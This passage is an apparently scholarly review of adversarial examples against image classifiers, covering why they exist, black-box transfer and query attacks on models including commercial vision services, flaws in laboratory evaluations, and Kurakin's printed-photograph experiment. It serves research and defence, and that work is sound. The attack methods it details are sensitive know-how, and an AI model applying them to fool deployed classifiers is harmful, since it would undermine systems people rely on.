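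Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was just copying the old one through its mistakes, which is known as distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't be copying weights. They said that if it is copying features, that is their own hypothesis. This is a fair reply, since copied features would help on new photographs only if they generalised.

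It is less clear whether the patterns are useful in general. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them with methods that learn from images without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. Non-robust features that worked well in ordinary supervised training were of little use with these methods, while robust features remained useful. The paper calls the non-robust features shortcuts tied to a particular way of training. The 43.7% result still stands, but this finding weakens the idea that networks detect something about deer that people miss. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights.

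### The geometry of many dimensions

Other researchers have asked whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which a network had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, their network made no errors on 20 million random points. Yet with an attack that moved along the sphere, and so never left the true class, they found errors an average of 0.18 away from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

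They proved that this follows from the geometry. On a sphere in n dimensions, if a classifier gets a fraction μ of the points wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The classifier does best by gathering its errors in a single cap around a pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, so even a small cap reaches almost that far. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million allows about 0.23. To roughly double the distance, the classifier has to make 100,000 times fewer errors.

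The bound does not constrain a perfect classifier, and a simple network suited to the task became perfect when it had unlimited training data. When trained on a million examples, the network still made no errors on random tests, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes. For typical points, the errors in different directions cancelled out, but an attacker could choose directions in which they did not cancel.

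Real images fit this account less well. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59. For an actual network with 0.7% errors, the average distance was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow much more robustness than the network achieved.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a related result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images, and let U be the highest density of that class relative to an even spread. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified or within L2 distance ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

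1 − U·e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.97%, even though a change of size 1 is small in a 10,000-pixel image space, where opposite corners are 100 apart. But U = 1 describes images of pure noise. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space, which can make U so large that the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is also weak for the per-pixel limits that most image attacks use.

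A classifier's vulnerability seems to depend more on the complexity of the images than on their number of pixels. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the L2 perturbation at which adversarial examples become unavoidable. It also doubles the length of the image vector, so the perturbation stays the same relative to the image. Ordinary training produced more vulnerable classifiers on the larger images, but training on adversarial examples removed this effect. They also compared enlarged digits (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 values) and found the photographs far easier to attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also finds an effect of dimension in experiments, but reports that real data violate key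 assumptions of the geometric theories.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the geometry of a classifier's classes. Starting from random noise, they searched for images that a CIFAR-10 network assigned to a class with over 90% confidence. By one measure, these images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of a class varied along about 10. If the images a network labels "cat" fill nearly the whole space, every dog image is close to one of them, so a small change can turn the label from "dog" to "cat". Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust, as this explanation predicts.

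The correlation is useful evidence, but the dimension is harder to interpret. If each search moves only a short way from its own noise image, the results will spread over nearly every dimension anyway, so the measure may partly reflect how close every class is to the noise images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found in 2014 that a digit classifier assigned a class to 98% of pure noise images with more than 50% confidence.

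### Many features in few dimensions

Researchers who study the inside of networks think that a layer represents each feature, such as "wheel", as a direction in the space of its outputs. A layer with 512 outputs has room for only 512 directions at right angles. If it has to represent more features than that, some directions must overlap, which is called superposition. When the network reads feature j, it gets

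aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over the other features i,

where a is how active a feature is and v is its direction. On ordinary images few features are active, so the sum is small. Now suppose "wheel" overlaps by 0.1 with 100 other features, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.05. The reading for "wheel" rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 with no wheel in the picture. This is the same adding-up of small effects as in the linear explanation, but it happens among features instead of pixels.

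Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable, using small networks that packed 100 features into 20 dimensions. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks packed in more of them. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, according to a review by Arora et al. (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Training on adversarial examples reduced the packing. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but they had no way to control it in a full-sized image network. Their evidence there was indirect. A tool for separating features worked better on robust networks.

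Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the best attack on small linear networks from the overlaps between classes. Projected gradient descent found nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be identical). When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the overlaps disappeared, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. These networks were also linear, so linearity alone is not enough to make a model vulnerable.

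Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of a CIFAR-10 image network to 2 dimensions, so the directions for the 10 classes had to overlap. The overlaps predicted how an attack would move the scores of the classes it was not targeting, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Standard CIFAR-10 networks have more last-layer dimensions than classes and are still easy to attack, and Salvatore and colleagues measured 0% robust accuracy on one of them. Overlap between the final class directions is therefore probably not the main cause in these networks, though overlap in earlier layers might be. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

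### Findings that separate the explanations

Some of the best-known facts about adversarial examples do little to decide between these explanations. Near-linear behaviour, shared patterns and superposition would all produce perturbations that look like noise and often fool other networks. The geometric bounds, however, hold wherever a classifier's errors lie, so they don't explain why two networks would share errors.

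The relabelling experiment counts against any theory in which adversarial examples are only accidents of one network. But it doesn't clearly favour the non-robust features account over the linear one. Goodfellow and colleagues supposed that deep networks behave like a linear classifier trained on the same data, and a perturbation along that classifier's weights would also carry information about real classes. Gorton and Lewis make a similar argument for superposition.

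A companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tests the roles of linearity and image size more decisively. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used, then trained an ordinary network on them with standard training. It classified 85.4% of normal test images correctly, and 48.2% under attack with an L2 limit of 0.25. A network trained on the original images classified only 4.5% correctly under the same attack. Both networks had the same architecture, training method and number of input pixels, so none of these can be the whole explanation for the vulnerability.

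### Whether people are misled in the same direction

If perturbations contain real patterns, people might be slightly sensitive to them too. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people images for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes. Perturbations designed to fool many networks at once shifted their answers towards the attack's target class. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. When asked, for example, which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, people chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when neither picture showed a cat. These biases in forced choices are small, and a person with time to look still recognises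 the original object, but they suggest that people are slightly sensitive to some of the patterns networks rely on.

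## Attacks on a model the attacker cannot inspect

The gradient attacks described so far need the model's parameters. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers normally keeps these secret, and a customer who uploads a picture gets back only a label, sometimes with scores. Researchers have published two kinds of attack that work without the parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an adversarial example on a surrogate model, which she can inspect, and then submits it to the target. In a query attack, she sends the target many versions of an image and uses the returned labels or scores to decide what to change next.

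Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker has and what the target returns. The main cases are:

| Route | What the attacker needs | What she sees of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a ready-made surrogate | A model for a similar task, or data to train one | Nothing until the final attempt |
| Transfer from a surrogate trained on the target's answers | A few starting images and some queries | Labels |
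| Score-based queries | Up to thousands of queries per image | Scores for all classes, or for the top few |
| Label-only queries | Usually many more queries | The winning class |

### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker with almost no data can still build a useful surrogate. They collected a small set of images, sent them to the target, and trained their own network on the labels that came back. They needed more labels than that, but random noise was no use as a source of new images, probably because it looks nothing like the target's normal inputs. So they made new images from the old ones:

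x_new = x + λ·sign(∇ₓF_c(x)).

Here c is the class the target gave to image x, F_c is the surrogate's output for that class, and λ is a step of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The formula is close to the fast gradient sign method, but it is used here to find images whose labels would reveal the most about the target's decision boundary. The attacker sends these images to the target for labelling, retrains the surrogate and repeats. The collection doubles each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

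Their main target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained networks automatically on customers' data. The classifier was 94.97% accurate and returned only labels. One surrogate, built from 150 standard test digits, reached 81.2% accuracy. Another, built from 100 digits the researchers had written on a laptop trackpad, reached 67.0%. With ε = 0.3, MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images made on the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made on the second. A change of 0.3 is about 77 of the usual 255 brightness levels, so the perturbations were plainly visible, though the digits remained readable.

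A mediocre copy of the target was therefore enough. In an experiment with traffic signs, examples from a surrogate with 60% accuracy also transferred about as well as those from surrogates with 71% accuracy, and the target misclassified between 64% and 69% of the examples. Across nine surrogate designs tested on digits, the transfer rate ranged from 43% to 76%, so design mattered more than Papernot and colleagues suggest when they call its effect limited.

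In a second paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) asked whether the surrogate has to be the same kind of model as the target. They trained five kinds of digit classifier and tested examples made to fool each one on the others. Decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no tests, misclassified between 47% and 89% of the examples, depending on their source. The deep network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 1% and 38%. When all five models voted, the result was still wrong for up to 44% of the examples.

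They also attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries, a logistic regression surrogate produced images that the Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of the time and the Google model 88.94%. Amazon's service turned out to also use logistic regression, which probably helped, since a deep network surrogate reached 87.44% against it with the same number of queries.

In all three commercial tests, the researchers uploaded the training data themselves, and the company's software trained a model for their account. The tests were therefore not attacks on Amazon's or Google's own products. The attack stage used only labels, so it was a fair test of the method, but nobody was relying on these classifiers. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes the Google Prediction API, the service in Papernot's experiment, from Google Cloud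 Vision. Customers trained the Prediction API on their own data, whereas Cloud Vision comes ready-made and Google trained it on large amounts of its own data.

### Groups of surrogates

Attacks that transfer between models on small, simple images of digits might not transfer on realistic photographs. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), using five ImageNet networks: three versions of ResNet, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. For the targeted attacks, they hand-picked a wrong class that was far from the true one.

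Each network misclassified between 61% and 95% of the untargeted examples made on another. Targeted examples nearly always produced the chosen label on the surrogate, but another network gave that label to at most 4% of them. It often gave a different wrong label instead.

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several models at once is more likely to fool one more. They averaged the output probabilities of four networks, each with weight αᵢ, and minimised

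−log(Σ αᵢJᵢ(x′)ₜ),

where Jᵢ(x′)ₜ is the probability that network i gives to the target class t. They then tried the result on the fifth network. It gave the chosen label to 46%, 43% and 38% of the images when it was one of the ResNets, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. Each ResNet had two close relatives among its four surrogates, which may explain the difference, although single ResNets had not been especially good surrogates for each other. Untargeted examples made on four networks fooled the fifth at least 94% of the time.

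However, the perturbations were large. The root-mean-square change per pixel value was about 23 brightness levels for attacks using a single surrogate, 17 for untargeted attacks using a group of surrogates, and 30 for targeted attacks using a group. All three averages exceed the limit of 16 that Kurakin and colleagues considered slight noise. Perturbations with a root-mean-square change under 2 fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly.

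The researchers also submitted the same images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service they had no part in training, with its own training data and list of labels. Of the targeted images made on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the picture, and 18% received labels close to the intended class. For images made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. These figures are rough because the researchers judged the labels by eye. Other groups have since tried transfer attacks on the sign recognition in commercial cars and on the model Gmail uses to identify file types.

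### Why examples transfer

The simplest explanation is that models trained for the same task learn similar things. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regression models trained on different sets of 3s and 7s. Their weights look alike, so the same perturbation works on both. In deep networks, shared non-robust features would have the same effect.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned this into something measurable. Write g for the gradient of the target's loss at an image and ĝ for the surrogate's. With an L2 limit of ε, the attacker's best single step on the surrogate is ε·ĝ/‖ĝ‖. If the target's loss is roughly linear nearby, this step raises it by

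ε·(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε·‖g‖·cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the target would get ε‖g‖, so the cosine is the share of the white-box damage that transfers.

For a two-pixel image with ε = 0.1, a target gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so a white-box attack raises the loss by 0.5. A surrogate gradient of (4, 3) has a cosine of 24/25 with the target's, so an attack computed from it raises the loss by 0.48. A surrogate gradient of (4, −3) is at right angles to the target's, so the attack does not raise the loss. If the target's gradient were (1.5, 2) instead, an attack from any surrogate would raise the loss by half as much.

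Demontis and colleagues draw from this analysis the two factors they consider most important. The first is the target's vulnerability, which depends on the size of its gradient. Targets with stronger regularisation (a penalty during training that keeps a model simple) had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Gradient size is a guide to vulnerability only between models of the same type, so a linear model with a larger gradient than a neural network isn't necessarily easier to fool.

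The second factor is the complexity of the surrogate, or how closely it can fit its training data. A complex surrogate has an uneven loss, with many small peaks that depend on the examples it was trained on. An attack that reaches one of these peaks may fail because the target has no peak in the same place. A simpler surrogate has a smoother loss that changes less from one training set to another, so inputs that raise its loss are more likely to raise the target's too. However, the attack needs a larger perturbation, which fits Liu's finding that very small perturbations transferred poorly.

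They tested the theory by training classifiers to tell 8s from 9s, using entirely different training images for the surrogates and the targets. For each type of model, the simpler version made the better surrogate on average, and cutting the surrogate's training data to a fifth made little difference. Tests on features extracted from Android malware gave broadly similar results. One exception was the random forest, a collection of decision trees. It was easy to fool on digits, where one tree's decision depended on whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002. It was much more robust on malware, because the attack changed only a few features and so left many of the trees unaffected.

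The theory is harder to reconcile with large image networks. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were almost at right angles, yet untargeted examples transferred very well. One possible explanation is that the formula describes a single small step, while their attack took 100 steps and moved far from the original image. Another is that a cosine close to zero may not be negligible. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.05 would be far above chance. Liu and colleagues also plotted the region around one photograph that each network classified correctly. The regions had similar outlines, so transfer may depend more on shared boundaries than on shared gradients at the starting point.

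The advice to use simple surrogates may not carry over either. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, cite work on commercial vision services in which attacks built on simpler surrogates did not necessarily transfer better. They began their own study after trying to test large companies' models and realising that they did not know what data to train a surrogate on. They collected pictures for three two-class tasks, such as cats and dogs, separately from Google and Bing. They then ran about 13,000 tests, varying the source, the network design and the balance between classes. Attacks were considerably less effective when the surrogate and victim differed in any of these, even though both had been trained for the same task. In most earlier experiments, the attacker and defender had shared a dataset.

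### Queries that return scores

An attacker can estimate a classifier's gradient from the scores it returns. Suppose the classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.90 for "stop sign". If slightly brightening one pixel lowers this to 0.89, the attacker learns which way to change that pixel. Repeating the test for every pixel value gives an estimate of the whole gradient, which she can use as if she had the model's parameters.

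This is too slow for a photograph with 150,528 values, because a single gradient would take about that many queries. Later methods therefore change many pixels at once in random directions and combine the results into a rough estimate of the gradient. Others don't estimate the gradient at all. SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), picks a random direction from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and either adds it to the image or subtracts it, depending on the scores. The attack takes fewer than 20 lines of code, and they demonstrated it both in the laboratory and on Google Cloud Vision. The Square Attack, part of the AutoAttack suite described earlier, changes random square patches instead of single directions.

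Reported query counts vary a lot with the task. According to Suya and colleagues, attacks that see every score often find an untargeted example in under 100 queries. In one of their comparisons, the Square Attack succeeded on every image with an average of 2,317 queries. The average fell to 117 when they first tried examples made on four surrogates and used the Square Attack only on the images for which these failed. A published method that also used surrogates needed 1,242, and its inventors had compared it only with the Square Attack without surrogates.

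Commercial services usually return scores for only the top few classes. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) combined a group of surrogate models with queries in this setting, and reports a successful attack on Google Cloud Vision with about 400 queries. The result is a proof of concept and does not measure how often the attack succeeds. In their survey, Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed specifically for this kind of output, even though such output is common.

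### Queries that return only a label

An attacker who sees only the model's labels cannot tell whether a small change to the original image has brought it closer to being misclassified. For example, the label stays "stop sign" when the probability of that class falls from 0.90 to 0.60.

Most label-only (or decision-based) attacks therefore start from an image that already gets the wrong label for the original, such as a real picture of a yield sign when the original is a stop sign. They move this image towards the original while checking that the label stays wrong. Near the boundary, labels become informative again because a small change can flip them. The attack can use those flips to estimate the direction of the boundary, or try random moves and keep the ones that bring the image closer to the original. The first images are obviously altered, and the attack uses its remaining queries to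 make the change smaller.

Suya and colleagues report that for targeted attacks with a budget of 10,000 queries, the best label-only method succeeded about 20% of the time, while methods with access to all the scores succeeded almost always. Surrogates also help label-only attacks. *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2024) uses one to guide the search and reports about five times the success rate of competing methods at budgets of 100 and 250 queries.

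### Three mistakes in laboratory tests

Most of these figures come from models running on the researchers' own computers. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks* (2022, revised for a 2025 workshop), Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström argue that this has let attackers use information they would not have against a cloud service. They found such errors in the code or set-up of several standard attacks, including SimBA, the Square Attack and Bandits, and in newer work such as the label-only attack just mentioned.

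The most serious error is probably adding the perturbation after the image has been resized. A real service receives a full-size photograph and shrinks it to fit its network. In many experiments the attack starts from the shrunken version, which assumes that the attacker knows the network's input size and leaves far fewer pixels to search. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has about 20 times as many values as one of 224 by 224. Shrinking can also skip some of the original pixels. Changing those pixels doesn't affect the scores, so an attack that estimates gradients gets no information from the attempt.

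Researchers also often skip image encoding when they test attacks. Services such as Google Cloud Vision accept JPEG files, and JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, which can include part of the perturbation. Some attacks that succeed when researchers feed raw pixel values to the network would therefore fail after compression.

The last mistake is to allow impossible pixel values. A picture file cannot hold a brightness below 0 or above 255, but the software that runs a local network accepts such values. The Bandits attack did not clip its images to the valid range, so some of its apparent successes were images that nobody could have submitted.

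To measure the combined effect, Wu and colleagues ran three attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ε = 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries each. The Square Attack succeeded less often and needed more queries when it had to work through a cloud interface, and the success rate of Bandits fell sharply. SimBA barely changed, but it succeeded only about 5% of the time in either setting. Because they compared whole set-ups, the results don't separate the effects of the three mistakes. The cloud interface was DeepAPI, an open-source service they built to handle images as a commercial one would, and they don't report results for any named commercial service. The study is therefore good evidence that the usual laboratory set-up makes attacks look too effective, but it doesn't measure how well Google's or Amazon's classifiers resist them.

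They also point out that a local model can answer over 100 queries a second, while a cloud service takes between half a second and two seconds to answer one. Sending 1,000 queries to the cloud service therefore takes between 8 and 33 minutes, and typically costs $1. This is a serious obstacle to a researcher who wants to test 1,000 images, but much less of one to an attacker who needs a single image to work.

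### Errors that make attacks look weaker

Some flaws in these evaluations make attacks look weaker than they are. Suya and colleagues found that researchers usually stop transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks and 40 for targeted ones. When they let one targeted attack run longer, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still took less time than 40 steps of a slower attack. Stopping as soon as the surrogate is fooled is also a mistake, because examples often keep getting better at fooling the target long after that. The attacker can't tell when to stop, though. Against one target trained to resist attacks, success peaked after about ten steps, while the loss on the surrogate kept rising.

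The choice of test can hide these differences. Almost every attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time when any wrong class counts as a success, the perturbation limit is large and the target has no defence. Halving the limit to 8 brightness levels brought some success rates below 60%. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) similarly complain in *RobustBlack* that researchers have mostly tried recent black-box attacks on weakly defended models.

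### Perturbations that people can see

Black-box attacks often need larger or coarser perturbations than white-box ones, and a numerical limit doesn't guarantee that people will overlook them. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, asked 127 people to rate how altered a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images looked, from 0 ("not altered") to 3 ("very much visible"). The limit was ε = 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, the same as in Wu's tests. More than half the respondents gave the highest score to images from SimBA and the Square Attack. Only 9% of the ratings for the Square Attack were 0 or 1, compared with 27% for SimBA and 82% for SimBA-DCT, a version that adds smooth waves across the image instead of changing separate pixels.

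The respondents were probably mostly under 30, since the survey went out through student mailing lists and social media. People who had never heard of adversarial examples were more suspicious of everything, including the unaltered pictures. But both groups ranked the attacks in the same order.

The study also measured the effect of JPEG compression, this time with the limit doubled to 0.1. The attacks tried to make a network on the researchers' own computers classify cats as dogs. An image "survived" if compression lowered the network's confidence in "dog" by less than 0.05. By this strict test, 15% of the Square Attack's images survived, as did 2% of SimBA's and 1% of those from SimBA-DCT, the attack that people found hardest to see.

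Panebianco and colleagues designed an attack, ECLIPSE, to do better on both counts. They describe it as succeeding in 89% of cases after compression, but they count any image that lost less than 0.3 in confidence as a success. ECLIPSE stops searching as soon as the network's confidence in the wrong class passes 0.5, so an image could lose nearly 0.3 and no longer be misclassified. By the stricter measure, 19% survived, only slightly more than for the Square Attack. The median image took 8,125 queries to make.

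## The printed-photograph experiment of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker can set the exact value of every pixel the classifier receives. A classifier that gets its pictures from a camera is harder to attack because the attacker can only put something in front of the lens, and the printing, lighting and camera all alter the pixel values. *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"*, a blog post from September 2016, describes the natural expectation that this noise would swamp the small changes that make an image adversarial. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by printing adversarial images, photographing the prints with a phone and running the classifier on the photographs.

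Researchers cite the paper under several different years, but all the dates refer to the same experiment. Kurakin and colleagues posted it online in July 2016 and last revised it in February 2017. It appeared in April 2017 in the workshop track of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Yampolskiy (2018) reprinted it as the eighth chapter of the edited collection *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*. The book came out on 23 August 2018, but some libraries catalogue it under 2019.

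### Printing, photographing and cropping

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier from the digital comparison described earlier, with the same three methods: the one-step fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and the iterative least-likely-class method. They ran each method with ε set to 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels, and computed the perturbations with full knowledge of the network.

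Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio saved the pictures in a lossless format and printed them at 600 dots per inch on an ordinary office printer, a Ricoh MP C5503. Each sheet held several pairs of pictures, each pair a clean picture and its adversarial copy. They photographed the sheets with a hand-held Nexus 5X phone in normal indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page. They deliberately did not control the exact angle, distance or lighting, because this variation might destroy perturbations that depend on precise pixel values, but they did not seek out awkward angles or bad light.

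Every sheet had a QR code in each corner. A program located the four codes, stretched the photograph until the codes were in fixed positions, and cut out each picture as a square of its original size. If the program could not find all four codes, the researchers discarded the whole photograph, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images.

Printing the pairs together was a good design choice. Both copies of a picture went through the same printer and camera under much the same conditions, so a large difference in accuracy between them almost certainly comes from the perturbation. The cropping is more debatable because it uses QR codes, which a camera in ordinary use does not have, to correct most of the tilt and return each picture to nearly the frame for which the attack was computed.

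For each combination of method and ε, Kurakin and colleagues ran the experiment on two selections of 102 images. They chose the first at random, to estimate how often an attack works on a picture the attacker did not choose. The second, which they called prefiltered, contained only pictures that the network classified correctly in the clean file and misclassified in the adversarial file, with the right class outside its top five. They also required the network to give its first choice a probability of at least 0.8. An attacker who knows the network can run this check before printing, and would expect the pictures that pass to be the most promising.

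### The destruction rate

Accuracy on the photographs doesn't show how many adversarial examples the camera spoiled. Some of the pictures never fooled the network, and it misclassified others before anyone altered them. Kurakin and colleagues therefore defined the destruction rate, which leaves both groups out:

d = Σ C(xₖ)·(1 − C(x′ₖ))·C(T(x′ₖ)) / Σ C(xₖ)·(1 − C(x′ₖ)).

The sums run over all the pictures, numbered by k. xₖ is a clean picture, x′ₖ is its adversarial copy, and T is the transformation, in this case printing, photographing and cropping. C equals 1 if the network classifies an image correctly and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the attack's real successes, the pictures that the network got right when clean and wrong when altered. The numerator counts how many of these the network classifies correctly again after the transformation.

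Suppose a researcher starts with 60 pictures. The network misclassifies 5 of them before they are altered, and the attack fails on another 5. The attack succeeds digitally on the remaining 50. If the network classifies 20 of those 50 correctly after they are printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 20/50, or 40%.

Other researchers adopted the measure. For example, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses it to compare how well different attacks withstand rotation, noise, blur and JPEG compression.

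### Accuracy on the photographs

The table gives top-1 accuracy on photographs at two of the four values of ε.

| Method | ε | Random: clean | Random: adversarial | Prefiltered: clean | Prefiltered: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 16 | 79.8% | 36.4% | 81.8% | 5.1% |
| One step | 4 | 72.5% | 52.9% | 81.4% | 32.4% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 72.9% | 49.0% | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 63.7% | 48.0% | 92.2% | 77.5% |
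| Least likely class | 16 | 71.1% | 60.0% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Least likely class | 4 | 76.8% | 75.8% | 93.9% | 91.9% |

For the one-step method at ε = 16, printing and photographing the adversarial images barely changed the network's overall accuracy. On the randomly chosen pictures, the network correctly classified 36.3% of the adversarial files and 36.4% of their photographs. The destruction rate was 12.5%, so photographing corrected some misclassifications, but it also introduced about as many new ones.

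The least-likely-class method was the strongest of the three on image files but the weakest on photographs of the printed images. At ε = 16, accuracy on the randomly selected adversarial images rose from 1.0% on the files to 60.0% on the photographs. The network classified 71.1% of the clean photographs correctly, so the attack lowered accuracy on photographs by only 11 percentage points. At ε = 4, it lowered accuracy by one point.

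Every adversarial picture in the prefiltered selection had fooled the network as a file, so the network's accuracy on the adversarial photographs is also the destruction rate. At ε = 16, this rate was 5.1% for the one-step examples and 87.5% for the least-likely-class examples. The network misclassified about 95% of the one-step photographs, compared with 18% of the clean photographs printed beside them.

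A destruction rate can make an attack look more effective than it is, because the formula doesn't account for errors on clean photographs. With the least-likely-class method at ε = 2, the prefiltered rate was 93.1%, which suggests that about 7% of the adversarial examples still fooled the network after being photographed. But the network also misclassified 7.8% of the clean photographs in that test, so there is no sign that the perturbation still had any effect. The images that still fooled the network were probably ones that photographed badly. The difference in error rate between clean and adversarial photographs is therefore often more informative.

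### Why the cruder perturbation survived

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks use subtler perturbations, which photographing is more likely to destroy. The one-step method changes nearly every pixel by the full 16 levels, whereas an iterative method adjusts individual pixels, often by a level or two, until their combined effect misleads this particular network. This combined effect makes the attack powerful on a digital file, but it depends on the pixel values reaching the network as computed.

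Printing an adversarial image and then scanning or photographing it changes its pixels. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, point out that a black-and-white laser printer cannot print grey. It prints patterns of black dots that the eye blends into grey, and their scanned printouts were darker and noisier than the originals. Colours also shift. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compares digital patterns with printed stickers of them, seen through a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed. That figure presumably includes pixels that were off by a single brightness level, but even errors that small can matter when the perturbation itself is built from such small steps.

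Prefiltering the pictures to keep those on which an attack had already succeeded with high confidence helped the one-step method but made the iterative methods do worse. This is surprising because such a selection ought to help the attacker. With the least-likely-class method at ε = 16, the network misclassified 40% of the randomly chosen adversarial photographs but only 12.5% of the prefiltered ones. For the basic iterative method, the misclassified share fell from 51% to 40%.

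Kurakin and colleagues inferred that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through delicate adjustments among pixels, and that photographing the image destroys these adjustments first. If so, high confidence on a digital image is a poor guide to whether the attack will still work after the image is printed and photographed.

Part of the effect probably comes from the filter itself. At ε = 16, the least-likely-class method succeeds on nearly every file, so for that method the filter mainly removes pictures that the network found hard to recognise. In the test with these settings, accuracy on the clean photographs was 71.1% for the random selection and 95.8% for the prefiltered one. Many of the "successes" in the random selection were therefore pictures that the network would have got wrong anyway.

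The one-step method fails on many files, so its filter also selects pictures that are unusually easy to fool. Accuracy on the clean photographs of these pictures was only 81.8%. This explanation fits the basic iterative method less well. At ε = 16, the network still correctly classified about 28% of that method's random files, not far below the 36.3% for the one-step method, yet prefiltering made the iterative attack less successful in the printed photographs.

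The filter therefore can't be the whole explanation. The destruction rate also leaves out pictures whose clean files the network misclassified, and it still rose after prefiltering, from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method and from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method. But pictures that the network recognises easily may also be the ones it most readily classifies correctly again once a perturbation has been damaged, and the experiment can't separate this effect from Kurakin and colleagues' explanation.

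### Brightness, contrast, blur, noise and JPEG

Printing and photographing an image changes it in many ways at once. To find out which changes stop adversarial images from fooling the classifier, Kurakin and colleagues applied simpler changes by computer, one at a time, to adversarial copies of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They used the same pictures throughout, which makes these comparisons more reliable than those using printed photographs.

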